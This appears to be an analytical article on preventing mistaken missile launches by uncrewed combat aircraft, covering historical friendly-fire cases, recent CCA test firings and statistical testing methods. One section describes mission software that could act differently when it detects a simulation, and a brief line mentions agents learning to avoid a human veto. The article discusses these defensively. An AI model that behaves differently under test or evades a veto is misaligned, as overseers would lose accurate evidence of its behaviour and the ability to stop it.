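Twenty-one years later, on 25 May 1982, a Royal Air Force Phantom crew in West Germany fired a live missile that they believed was a training round. They had joined an air-defence exercise and were making a practice attack on two RAF Jaguars returning to base. When the pilot pressed the release, a Sidewinder destroyed the tail of one Jaguar. The Jaguar's pilot ejected safely.

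The Phantom had live missiles because it was also on alert that day to intercept real intruders. Its crew had arrived late to the exercise and had a hurried briefing. The master arm switch should have been taped at safe, which would have blocked the shot and reminded the crew that their missiles were live. Nobody had taped it, according to Aviation Safety Network (2009), whose entry comes from users of the site and not from the inquiry. The second safeguard was a circuit breaker in the rear cockpit. The navigator insisted that he had pulled it, but investigators found that slight pressure could close it again, and he may have knocked it with his leg in a hard turn.

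A strip of tape would probably have prevented this shot. Neither the operations officer nor the fighter controller knew that the Phantom was armed. If the controller had known, the normal calls to the crew would have included a reminder to check that their switches were safe. A court martial found the pilot and navigator guilty of neglect and gave them a severe reprimand, the lightest sentence available.

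With no crew aboard, a CCA avoids the risk of a knee bumping a circuit breaker but loses the chance that someone will notice an unsecured switch. The nearest equivalent to the tape is for the ground crew to remove a part that the firing circuit needs, such as a plug, before a practice flight and keep it on the ground. No message from an operator or a program could then restore the circuit in the air.

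The Spanish Eurofighter that launched a missile over Estonia on 7 August 2018 is probably the same kind of case as the Phantom, though less is public about it. The aircraft was part of NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission, which guards real airspace, and that is probably why it had a live missile during an exercise. The missile was an AIM-120, the type the first CCA carry. The Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Estonia concludes its investigation of AMRAAM air-to-air missile incident last year* (2019) says the launch was caused by the pilot's failure to follow safety rules and "not by a systematic error". Spain's air force also found the pilot at fault, according to ERR News' *Defence ministry ends Spanish missile investigation, pilot error to blame*.

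Neither account explains what the pilot did in the cockpit. *Spanish Eurofighter Performs Unauthorized Missile Launch During NATO Exercise* (Molenda, 2018) notes that a Eurofighter pilot normally has to take several actions to fire, but that a visual mode for close combat skips some of the checks. The inquiries were still under way when it was written, and investigators were looking at whether the pilot had selected that mode by mistake, but the published findings don't settle the question.

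The Estonian Ministry of Defence judged the existing rules sufficient as long as crews follow them. That conclusion is weak because, whatever the pilot did, one person's breach of a rule was enough to launch a live missile in an exercise, with no physical barrier to prevent it. The Pentagon ranks rules and training last among safety measures. Using a missile without a motor would have prevented the launch, and leaving a plug on the ground very likely would have too.

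The reserved airspace was the measure that worked. Controllers had cleared the exercise area of civil traffic, so the missile endangered no airliner. The missile's direction also mattered. ERR News reports that it probably came down near a bog about 100 km to the north, while the Russian border was about 60 km to the east.

### Orders that meant different things

On 22 September 1987, a US Navy F-14 pilot shot down a US Air Force RF-4C reconnaissance jet during a NATO exercise in the Mediterranean. The RF-4C was making a mock attack on the carrier USS Saratoga, and the F-14's job was to intercept it. The War Zone's *The Bizarre Story Of How A Navy F-14 Shot Down* recounts how the pilot, Lieutenant Timothy Dorsey, and his radar officer followed the jet for about 15 minutes, then checked their weapons status with the ship and were told it was "red and free".

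Dorsey took this as an order to fire for real. His radar officer had announced a "simulated" missile shot over the radio moments earlier, but Dorsey apparently didn't hear it. When Dorsey asked in astonishment whether the ship wanted him to shoot, the officer told him to. A cockpit display showed that a real Sidewinder was ready. Both men in the RF-4C ejected, and the pilot, Michael Ross, suffered lasting spinal injuries.

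This may not have been a misunderstanding. A Navy investigation quoted in The Washington Times (2012) found that Dorsey knew the RF-4C was friendly, that the shot was "a deliberate act", and that he had reacted "in a purely mechanical manner". Dorsey testified that after a late change to the mission he believed the situation was real. He also said he had once failed a graded simulation because he didn't act decisively after hearing "red and free".

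If that last detail is true, the two explanations fit together, because training had rewarded an automatic response to a phrase that somebody then used in an exercise. This also shows a problem with faithful practice, since if it uses exactly the same words as combat, nobody can tell from the words which of the two is happening.

The US Navy could have used unarmed fighters for mock attacks, as interceptors had been flying unarmed against American bombers since 1961. A carrier may want armed fighters overhead even in an exercise, but it could keep them out of the mock attacks. Yet Vice Admiral Kendall Moranville, who commanded the US Sixth Fleet, wrote that the Navy had "no other choice" but to rely on its pilots' self-discipline and judgment.

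Five years later, shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992, the same ship, the Saratoga, mistakenly fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at the Turkish destroyer Muavenet, about three miles away, during an exercise. The opposing forces had orders to "actively seek and destroy each other", according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Aketepe v. United States* (1996), though every attack was supposed to be simulated. The missiles struck the Muavenet's bridge, killed five people, including the captain, and seriously injured 13 others.

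Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* reconstructs the events almost minute by minute, drawing on the Navy's court of inquiry. An officer in the combat centre arranged a simulated attack at short notice without making sure that everyone involved had been briefed. Late in the evening, a supervisor woke the missile crew, who were sleeping beside their equipment. One of them at first took it for an exercise, but the urgency in the officers' voices and the noise of jets on the deck convinced him that the threat was real.

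The missile crew's only voice link during the attack was to the target console operator in the combat centre. He had come on duty without a briefing, and nobody had used the word "exercise" to him. At 23:53, he requested permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The officers agreed, not knowing that the missile crew had learned this phrase as an order used only in real attacks. When one of the crew asked whether this was the real thing, the console operator said yes without checking. A crew member then set the launcher's switches to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate". The missiles launched at 00:04, and an officer protested that he had never said it was real.

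More than ten minutes passed between the order to arm and the launch, far longer than a CCA operator is likely to have. The court of inquiry recommended equipment that would let the officers in the combat centre veto a shot. This would help in other situations, but probably not in this one, because the officers believed the shot was simulated and had no reason to veto it. When they heard that the missiles would be ready in 45 seconds, they ordered the attack to proceed.

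The Saratoga also had physical barriers, unlike the Phantom with its unsecured switch. They failed because the person who removed them had the same false belief as the person who ordered him to. A barrier protects against a misunderstanding only if removing it requires someone who doesn't share that misunderstanding. In the Muavenet case, a key kept by the Saratoga's captain could have met this requirement. Naval Safety Command reports that the captain wasn't directly involved in the firing sequence and should have been.

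The inquiry put more weight on wording and checklists. The ship had no checklist for practice attacks, and no Navy school taught standard phrases for distinguishing real attacks from simulated ones. The court concluded that a compulsory checklist would most likely have prevented the launch, even though the officers didn't understand their own orders. This is plausible because such a checklist would start with the state of the launcher rather than anyone's understanding of the situation. The combat centre was not obviously weak either, since an inspector had rated it the best of the carriers he had visited.

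Leaving out the rocket motors would have prevented all five launches. A separate live-fire permission, issued by a commander for a named target and enforced by a gate, would probably have prevented the shootings of the Jaguar, the RF-4C and the Muavenet. Somebody pressed a button on purpose in each case, but it's hard to imagine a commander permitting live fire against any of those targets. The permission requirement would not have prevented the B-52 launch, and there is too little information to judge the one in Estonia. On a CCA, "simulate" and "live" should therefore be different kinds of authorisation, with no way to turn one into the other by repeating a phrase or changing a setting.

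### Who should know that the shot is simulated?

Everyone who can affect the shot should know that it is simulated. The operator's screen can match the real one except for a permanent, unmistakable border that marks practice, and the controllers and ground crew need the same information. However, people who know that nobody can die may approve targets more readily. Researchers who want to measure how operators behave when they think a shot is real can remove the border, but only when no aircraft involved carries a live weapon.

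If nobody is sure whether a shot is simulated or real, for instance after a lost message, the hardware should treat it as simulated and not release the missile, while the people should treat it as real and stop.

The hardware barrier and the flight software also need information about what is simulated. The flight software has to distinguish real aircraft from computer-generated ones, or the jet might swerve to avoid a simulated enemy and hit a real aircraft.

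The mission software that chooses targets and requests shots, by contrast, should behave the same way in practice and in combat. Otherwise, the practice doesn't test the behaviour that will be used in combat. Differences can arise by accident. A developer might add a line that skips a slow identification check during simulations, to save time, and forget to remove it. A learned program could also come to behave differently if its training data included the simulation setting and the behaviour associated with good results differed between the two cases.

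The surest way to prevent this is to withhold the switch setting from the mission software. The training missile can return the same messages as a real one, and the switch can sit downstream of the mission software, where the software cannot read it. Engineers can then confirm, by inspecting the design or by formal proof, that the setting cannot reach the software.

Testers can also compare the two settings directly by playing the same recorded engagement to the software twice, once at "simulate" and once at "live", on ground hardware with no missile attached. If both runs use the same random numbers, every output should match, including the chosen target, the flight path and the moment of each request, and any mismatch needs an explanation.

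If the results still vary from run to run, testers have to compare rates. Suppose the software requests a shot in 360 of 1,000 runs marked "simulate" and in 300 of 1,000 marked "live". If the setting made no difference, the gap between the two rates would typically be about 2 percentage points, which is the standard error:

√(2 × 0.33 × 0.67 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

The observed gap of 6 points is nearly three times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 such comparisons, so the testers should assume that the setting matters until they find another cause.

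These paired runs can't detect subtler clues. Simulated aircraft might move too smoothly, appear at exact one-second intervals or always have track numbers above 9000. A learned program could respond to any of these without seeing the setting. Testers can look for such clues by training a second program to sort recordings into real and simulated, using only the data that the mission software receives. If half the recordings are real and the second program is right 95% of the time, the data contain a clue that the mission software could also use. A score near 50% is reassuring but not conclusive, since a better program might find a clue that this one missed.

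Testers probably can't remove every clue, because no simulation is perfect, but they can make the clues less useful by adding noise and gaps from real flights to the simulated data. After a real launch, they can recreate the engagement in simulation and check whether the software makes the same decisions at the same moments. If it doesn't, some of the earlier simulated shots need repeating.

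## What have the simulated and live shots shown so far?

By early December 2026, four types of uncrewed jet built to fly with crewed fighters had each fired an air-to-air missile in a test. Two were American CCAs, one was Turkish and one was Australian. Other tests used a simulated missile or ended before any shot. Most public accounts come from the makers and their customers, who describe the flying in more detail than the decision to fire.

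### Precedents

Operators were consenting to simulated attacks by uncrewed jets more than 20 years ago. In April 2004, Boeing's X-45A, an experimental US aircraft, dropped an unarmed guided bomb on a range in California. In February 2005, two X-45As on patrol were sent against a simulated air-defence site. Their software determined which aircraft was better placed to attack, an operator on the ground consented, and that aircraft made a simulated strike. BAE Systems planned a similar mission for Taranis, a British demonstrator that first flew in 2013. Taranis would search an area and report a target, and a human commander would check the target and authorise a simulated attack.

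DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether AI could fly a dogfight. In December 2022, AI programs flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, against simulated opponents. In September 2023 they flew it against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A and no missiles fired. The first announcements didn't mention that the two jets exchanged data directly the whole time. The Air Force disclosed this later, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. An enemy wouldn't transmit its position, so the dogfight was good evidence about manoeuvring but almost none about finding a target.

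### Centaur on a Gripen E

Centaur is an AI agent for air combat made by the German company Helsing. In May and June 2025 it flew a Gripen E, a Swedish fighter built by Saab, over the Baltic Sea under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency. Saab's press release, carried in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), lists three flights, the first on 28 May. On the last one, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* describes the first two as conducted "via a simulator". Saab counts all three as flights of the real jet, so this probably means the opponents were simulated.

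The two companies describe the shots differently. Helsing (2025) announced that Centaur "gave fire commands to the pilot", while Saab wrote that it "cued the pilot to fire". A pilot can ignore a cue, so Saab's wording fits a rule that requires the pilot's consent. Helsing's wording suggests that the pilot was meant to carry out the software's decision. Both descriptions could fit the same cockpit and the same symbol on the screen, so it matters more how often the pilot declined to fire and whether anyone expected him to.

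A safety pilot was also ready to take over the flying, as Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports. That safeguards against a crash but not against a wrong choice of target, which a pilot might not notice while the jet was flying well.

Saab also tested Centaur with changing mission parameters and without essential data, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. The missing-data test is one of the more useful ones, because software should be less likely to propose a shot when it has less information. The result to look for is how often Centaur still told the pilot to fire.

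### The MQ-20's simulated shoot-down

On 11 June 2025, General Atomics flew an MQ-20 Avenger with mission autonomy software supplied by the US government. According to the company's account in AviationPros' *Newest GS-ASI Autonomous Jet Demo Includes Successful Simulated Shoot-Down* (2025), the MQ-20 kept station with several real aircraft, patrolled a simulated combat area, intercepted two real aircraft and took a successful simulated missile shot at them. It then switched in flight to Shield AI's Hivemind program, which flew a similar mission.

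General Atomics' list of what the aircraft did includes "Make decisions autonomously", followed immediately by "Team with human command-and-control". Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that the MQ-20 "made its own engagement decisions", which is a much stronger claim than the company's list supports. The autonomous decisions could have been about which way to turn, which of the two aircraft to attack or whether to fire at all. A person may have selected the targets, approved the shot, had only a veto or had no part in it.

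Changing software in flight can create a problem if an operator has already authorised an attack. The new program may interpret the permission differently, or may not have received the message that withdrew it. The safest rule is that every switch cancels all permissions and returns the aircraft to "armed but held". Neither account mentions such a rule, which could be tested cheaply with a simulated missile.

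### Flights that stopped before a shot

The US Navy flew its two BQM-177A target jets against simulated enemies on 11 December 2025, after a flight in August had checked the basic flight controls and behaviours. NAVAIR reports that in December the jets "responded according to their mission tasking". That could mean anything from turning towards the intruders to a simulated attack. A programme official called the December test the Navy's first flight of a "fully autonomous aircraft" on a mission beyond the remote operator's sight. But a virtual F/A-18 assigned the areas to defend, so "fully autonomous" seems to mean that nobody was steering the jets.

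The X-62A flew again in April 2026, this time with an infrared sensor pod. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 training jet over eight flights. The pod tracked the T-38 and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position. This is a clear advance on the 2023 dogfight because the agent used data from a sensor on its own aircraft.

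Lockheed Martin calls this a "closed-loop AI combat test", but its account ends with the aircraft in position and describes no shot, real or simulated. People were also aboard; a photo caption published by DefenseScoop (2026) describes a research director and a squadron commander leaving for one of the flights on 16 April.

The figure of 27 is hard to interpret because Lockheed Martin doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were 40, for example, the agent failed in about a third of them. The flights also didn't test identification, since everyone involved knew what the target was. An infrared sensor can locate an aircraft well, but it often provides poor evidence of whose aircraft it is.

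A second test programme on the X-62A that month is closer to release logic. In Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force briefly mentions tests of "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by users. This sounds like a runtime monitor, but the Air Force doesn't name the limits or report whether the rules were ever triggered.

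### Kizilelma, November 2025

Turkey's Kizilelma, made by Baykar, was the first of the four jets to fire at a target and hit it. Its fifth prototype did so off Sinop on the Black Sea coast. Most reports date the test to 29 November 2025, though TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* gives 28 November.

Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* reports that testers launched a fast, jet-powered target aircraft, which Kizilelma detected and tracked with its own radar. Kizilelma then fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish radar-guided missile meant for targets beyond visual range. C4ISRNET (2025) reports a direct hit, citing Baykar and the Turkish defence ministry.

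Baykar said the test showed an uncrewed aircraft "independently employing" such a missile against a target outside the operator's line of sight, according to Turkish Minute (2025). By Baykar's account, Kizilelma found its target without help from another aircraft's radar, which supports part of this claim. But the reports focus on the radar, the missile and the hit, and don't make clear who authorised the shot. The mention of an operator suggests a person had some part in it.

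Five F-16s took part in the test, one of them as a safety chase plane, and a large Akinci drone filmed it, so friendly aircraft were nearby at some point. If Kizilelma was tracking them on radar when it fired, the test would be weak evidence that the system can tell a target apart from friendly jets. The test would not show this if they were all behind Kizilelma, because its radar would then have had only the target to detect.

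It is also unclear how many missiles Kizilelma fired. It carried two, and most reports describe one launch, but Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, writes that it launched both, with only one aimed at a physical target. The other launch may have been a rehearsal against a simulated target or a failure.

According to Janes, Baykar announced on 21 February that another of its drones, an Akinci, had since shot down an aerial target with a small munition called Eren. The Akinci is a large, slow aircraft rather than a jet wingman, so the shot adds little evidence about CCA.

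### MQ-28, December 2025

The Australian test has the most informative public account. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, shot down a Phoenix jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia. It used an AIM-120. Boeing (2025) lists the steps:

1. The MQ-28, an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A took over responsibility for the MQ-28.
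3. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data.
4. The MQ-28 adjusted its position and received authorisation from the E-7A.
5. The MQ-28 fired and destroyed the target.

Here, the human approval came after identification and after the aircraft had moved into position, so it was probably much closer to the launch than approval given in an early tasking would be. The handover of control also came before the authorisation, which avoids the problem of one person inheriting another's permission.

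The Super Hornet identified the target, and an operator in the E-7A authorised the shot. The operator could have checked the identification independently by comparing the Super Hornet's track with data from the E-7A's own powerful radar. Boeing doesn't say whether the operator could do this or saw only the shared track, in which case both people would have relied on the same evidence.

Boeing calls the MQ-28 launch an "autonomous weapon engagement" and says it shows "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities". But the sequence Boeing describes is good evidence of human control, because a crewed fighter found the target and a person authorised the attack. The MQ-28's software flew the aircraft, moved it into position and carried out the launch. Under US policy, this would be a semi-autonomous engagement, provided the operator was approving an attack on that particular target.

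The team took the shot "from idea to execution in just nine months", an officer told the Australian Department of Defence (2025), and Boeing says integration and testing took less than eight months. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* reports that an MQ-28 also carried an inert version of the missile during the same trial. Boeing's Steve Parker had said a month earlier that an E-7A Wedgetail had already controlled two real MQ-28s and a virtual one, with a target.

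Designing an aircraft without a cockpit can remove safeguards that no one decided to remove. Sergeant James Howitt, who helped load the missile, was used to working with a pilot and doing checks in the cockpit. The MQ-28 has no cockpit, so someone has to confirm by other means that every switch is safe while people work under a live missile. Howitt said the crew adapted quickly, but he didn't describe what replaced the cockpit checks.

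### YFQ-44A, July 2026

The American shots followed a longer build-up, which the Air Force has disclosed in outline. After the YFQ-44A's captive-carry flights, further tests checked the data link between aircraft and weapon and confirmed that the aircraft executed the operator's commands "precisely" in a simulated environment, according to the U.S. Air Force. This is the closest thing to a test of release logic in anything published about these aircraft. The safeguards had some useful testing before the first launch if the commands included "hold", "abort" and a consent that arrived too late, but not if the testers sent only "fire".

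The launch seems to have taken place on 10 July, five days before the announcement. That date appears on an official photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Test phase* (2026). An operator selected the digital target by tasking the aircraft to attack it, and software seems to have handled the rest of the attack.

Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes General Wilsbach, the chief of staff, as saying that the missile didn't just come off the aircraft but "was tracking the target". He declined to say more, citing operational security. The claim is puzzling because a computer-generated aircraft reflects no radar signal, so the missile's own radar can't detect it. The most likely explanation is that the missile steered towards positions sent over the data link. If so, the shot would be good evidence that the link to the missile kept working after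 launch, but it would not have tested the missile's homing.

Anduril called the shot "beyond-line-of-sight", which may describe the operator's link or the distance to the simulated target. If it describes the link, the command probably went through a satellite or another relay and took longer to arrive than one from a nearby fighter would. Anduril didn't publish the delay, so the test doesn't help in setting the time allowed for a veto.

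General White said the launch let the programme check its digital models against "actual data". This is a sound reason to fire a missile without a target, because if the missile separated from the aircraft as the models predicted, engineers can rely more on simulated launches at similar speeds and heights. But a missile launch does not test the models used to estimate the risk of a wrong shot, such as how often the software mislabels an airliner.

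### YFQ-42A, November 2026

In November, a YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at a digital target over the China Lake range in California. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, calls the missile live, but, as in July, this may mean only that a real missile left the aircraft.

The new element was the YFQ-42A's internal bay. The YFQ-44A carries missiles under its wings, while the YFQ-42A has to open its bay doors and push the missile clear before the missile can fly away safely. The release logic therefore has more to control and can fail in more ways, such as when a door opens only partly. Closed doors could also serve as another barrier to release, as long as the mission software can't open them by itself.

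Less is public about the decision to fire in November than about the one in July. The Air Force's release, quoted by Rogoway, says that earlier flights had checked how the aircraft carried out operator commands, as for the YFQ-44A. There is no public step-by-step account like Anduril's, and the reports don't name the mission software. UAS Vision's *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone with Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* says the YFQ-42A's first semi-autonomous mission used Collins Aerospace's Sidekick, but that doesn't show which software the aircraft ran in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that a General Atomics spokesperson declined to discuss lessons learned.

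### Larger exercises

Both American types also flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in July 2026, in an exercise that included "simulated scenarios", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Hivemind had flown several CCA together for the first time and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Flying in groups adds a safety risk because a false track or a bad permission can spread from one aircraft to the next.

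The next test is Emerald Flag, an exercise led from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) cites flight-tracking data showing that four CCA, two of each type, flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to nearby Tyndall at the start of December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit that is working out how to use CCA, said in September that Emerald Flag would be the first live demonstration of a complete "end-to-end chain". The CCA would join crewed fighters on a mock offensive against enemy aircraft.

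Bartlett's list of things to learn included "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" A crowded exercise is a much better place to test this than an empty range, because the pilot will have other tasks and the sky will contain aircraft that nobody should select. As of 3 December there were no results. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" afterwards and wouldn't discuss its test plans.

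### The recent tests compared

| Date | Aircraft and mission software | Target | Who authorised the shot | What was simulated or inert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | Gripen E, Centaur | Real Gripen D on the last flight | Pilot, after a cue from the software | The shots, and probably the earlier opponents |
| 11 June 2025 | MQ-20, government software, then Hivemind | Two real aircraft | Not disclosed | The missile |
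| 29 November 2025 | Kizilelma, software unclear | Jet-powered target drone, hit | Unclear | Nothing reported |
| 8 December 2025 | MQ-28, Boeing software | Jet-powered target drone, destroyed | Operator aboard an E-7A | Nothing reported |
| 11 December 2025 | Two BQM-177As, Hivemind | Two computer-generated aircraft | No shot described | The enemy and the lead fighter |
| April 2026 | X-62A, AI agent with infrared pod | Real T-38 | No shot described | Nothing reported |
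| July 2026 | YFQ-44A, Lattice | Computer-generated aircraft | Operator, by tasking the attack | The target; the missile was inert |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A, software unclear | Computer-generated aircraft | Not described | The target |

The four missile launches show that these jets can carry a missile safely and release it on command, and that the links involved can work. None of the reports mentions damage to the launching aircraft or a missile launching without an order. Safe carriage and release on command are real achievements for first shots, and every other safeguard would be irrelevant without them.

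In combat, a CCA may have to find a target with its own sensor, get a person's approval to fire and hit a physical target. No test in the table clearly combined all three. Kizilelma used its own radar and hit its target, but it is unclear whether a person approved the shot. The MQ-28 had a documented approval and a hit, but a crewed fighter found the target. The YFQ-44A had a documented operator but nothing to find or hit. The X-62A found and followed a real aircraft but did not fire.

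The word "autonomous" obscures these differences. Boeing used it for an aircraft that relied on others for both the track and the permission, while Baykar used "independently" for one that used its own radar. Makers have a commercial reason to stress autonomy, and the Air Force has a political reason to stress human control. It is more useful to find out which person or program picked the target than to rely on either word.

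### What is missing from the public accounts

Public accounts of these tests don't appear to report any refused shot, late veto, link lost after authorisation or false identification, and they give no count of failures. Some failures, such as the software applying a consent to the wrong authorisation, leave only a log entry. The clearest setback on record is the crash of a YFQ-42A in the California desert in 2026. The type stayed on the ground for about a month and returned to flight in May.

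The public evidence doesn't establish that the safeguards failed or went untested. The Air Force may have run many tests, on the ground and in flight, in which a shot was refused, and kept the results secret because some could help an enemy. A first missile launch is also poorly suited to testing refusals, because its planners clear the airspace, choose one target and want the missile to launch.

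The launches are also not evidence that the aircraft holds fire when it should, because an aircraft that fires on command would pass these tests even if its gate were stuck open. To test the gate, someone has to send a request that it should block.

The lack of announcements is somewhat stronger evidence against a successful test of the safeguards than against a failed one. Some invented figures show why. If there is a 50% chance that a programme has successfully tested a refused shot in flight, and it would announce such a success one time in three, hearing nothing lowers the chance to 40%. If there is instead a 50% chance that a test has failed, and the programme would admit a failure one time in 20, hearing nothing lowers that chance only to 49%. Makers do publicise mid-air software changes and formation flights. Announcing that an aircraft had held its fire when its operator refused a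 shot would support the Air Force's promise of human control and reveal very little to an enemy.

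## How many simulated shots does it take to find a rare fault?

A test in which a CCA refuses one bad shot shows that its gate can work. Measuring how often the gate fails takes thousands of runs, because a fault that occurs in one engagement in 1,000 usually won't appear in the first hundred.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a fault causes a wrong shot with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

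1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each run, 1,000 runs have only a 63% chance of revealing it. Raising that to 95% takes 2,995 runs. For a fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 runs.

Testers don't know *p*, so they have to reason backwards from their results. If all *n* runs were clean, they can rule out any failure rate so high that *n* clean runs would have been unlikely. The usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%, which gives a 95% upper bound on *p*:

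(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The shortcut works only for large *n*. For two clean shots it gives an impossible 150%, while the exact formula gives 78%.

| Clean runs, no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
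| about 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so testers then need about 4,740 runs to get below 1 in 1,000. If they fix the fault, the count restarts at zero because the repaired program is a new program.

The more engagements the aircraft will fly, the lower the rate of wrong shots per engagement has to be. If 500 CCA each flew ten engagements a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean five wrong shots a year, and 1 in 10,000 would mean one every two years.

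The computing time is manageable. At three minutes per engagement, 30,000 runs take 1,500 hours on one simulator, or 15 hours on a hundred. Running the simulation faster than real time would reduce this further, but the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that some decision software works properly only in real time.

### Which shots can be added together?

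Each of the two American CCA types has fired one missile in a publicly reported test. One clean launch leaves an upper bound of 95% on *p*, and combining the two would lower it to 78%. That lower figure isn't justified, because the formula assumes the same *p* in every run. The YFQ-42A has bay doors that can jam and the YFQ-44A doesn't, so a clean shot by the YFQ-44A is no evidence that the YFQ-42A's doors work. If one aircraft never failed and the other failed half the time, two clean shots would still happen half the time.

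For the opposite fault, firing when the aircraft should hold, the number of publicly reported trials is zero and the bound is 100%.

The same problem affects software. Three mission programs on two types of aircraft make six pairings, and each needs its own runs.

Even when every run uses the same aircraft and program, the runs are evidence of the failure rate in use only if they resemble the conditions of use. In a hypothetical example, 1% of real engagements have an airliner nearby, and the software wrongly fires at it in one in ten of those, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If the simulated engagements never include an airliner, 30,000 runs without a failure provide no evidence about this fault. Repeating one engagement 30,000 times in a simulator that gives the same result each time provides no more evidence than running it once.

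The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, other traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces can combine into billions or trillions of conditions. Testers can't run them all, so they have to sample them, and the bound depends on how well the sample represents the full set.

Developers shouldn't choose the whole sample, because they can tune a program, even unintentionally, to pass tests they have seen. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires an independent set of test data that testers keep from the developers. The set must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data.

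This manual doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to train the agents that may learn to avoid a veto. The Department of Defense plans to extend the manual when test procedures for such methods mature. Until then, it doesn't apply to any part of a CCA's mission software trained this way, though Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing.

### Finding rare faults faster

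Testers can find the airliner fault quickly if they already suspect it. If half the simulated engagements include an airliner, one run in 20 fails, and 59 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The failure rate in those runs is 50 times too high, but testers can correct for that. Airliners appear in 50% of the runs and 1% of real engagements, so each failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. In 10,000 runs there would be about 500 failures, and 500 × 0.02 / 10,000 gives the true rate of 1 in 1,000. This method is called importance sampling. The estimate would typically be off by about 4%, and plain random sampling would need more than 500,000 runs to be as accurate. But if airliners are really present in 5% of engagements instead of 1%, the estimate will be a fifth of the true rate, however many runs the testers do.

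Adaptive stress testing is more useful when nobody knows which conditions are dangerous. It uses a learning program to search for failures. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tried it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The search works like this:

1. At each step of a simulated encounter, the search program picks the random inputs, which here determine how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow.
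2. It earns a large reward if two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise it pays a penalty that grows with the distance between them.
3. It also loses points for unlikely inputs, so it prefers failures that could plausibly happen.
4. It repeats the encounter a thousand times or more, trying more often the choices that have scored well.

The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. When Lee and colleagues gave the search and plain random sampling the same computing time on a laptop, random sampling found no near-collisions.

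The search picked the inputs, so 18 in 100 is not the failure rate of ACAS X. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters, a later version had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. Many of the failures the search found were also far-fetched, such as those in which pilots first flew hard against their instructions, so people still have to decide which failures matter.

The search found one failure that could have a parallel in a group of CCA. The collision-avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs to coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three could then get the same instruction and keep converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this fault, which is good evidence that the search finds real faults.

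The method also works on other aviation software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) reports a predicted turn that ran about three nautical miles past the point where it should have ended.

To use the search on release logic, testers would reward it for wrong shots and let it vary link delays, transponder replies and the paths of other aircraft. They would also need to measure how close each run came to a wrong shot, because a gate's pass-or-block result doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to one. They could measure the time between a release and the deadline, or the target's distance from the edge of the permitted area. The search needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so testers could use it on a supplier's program without seeing the code.

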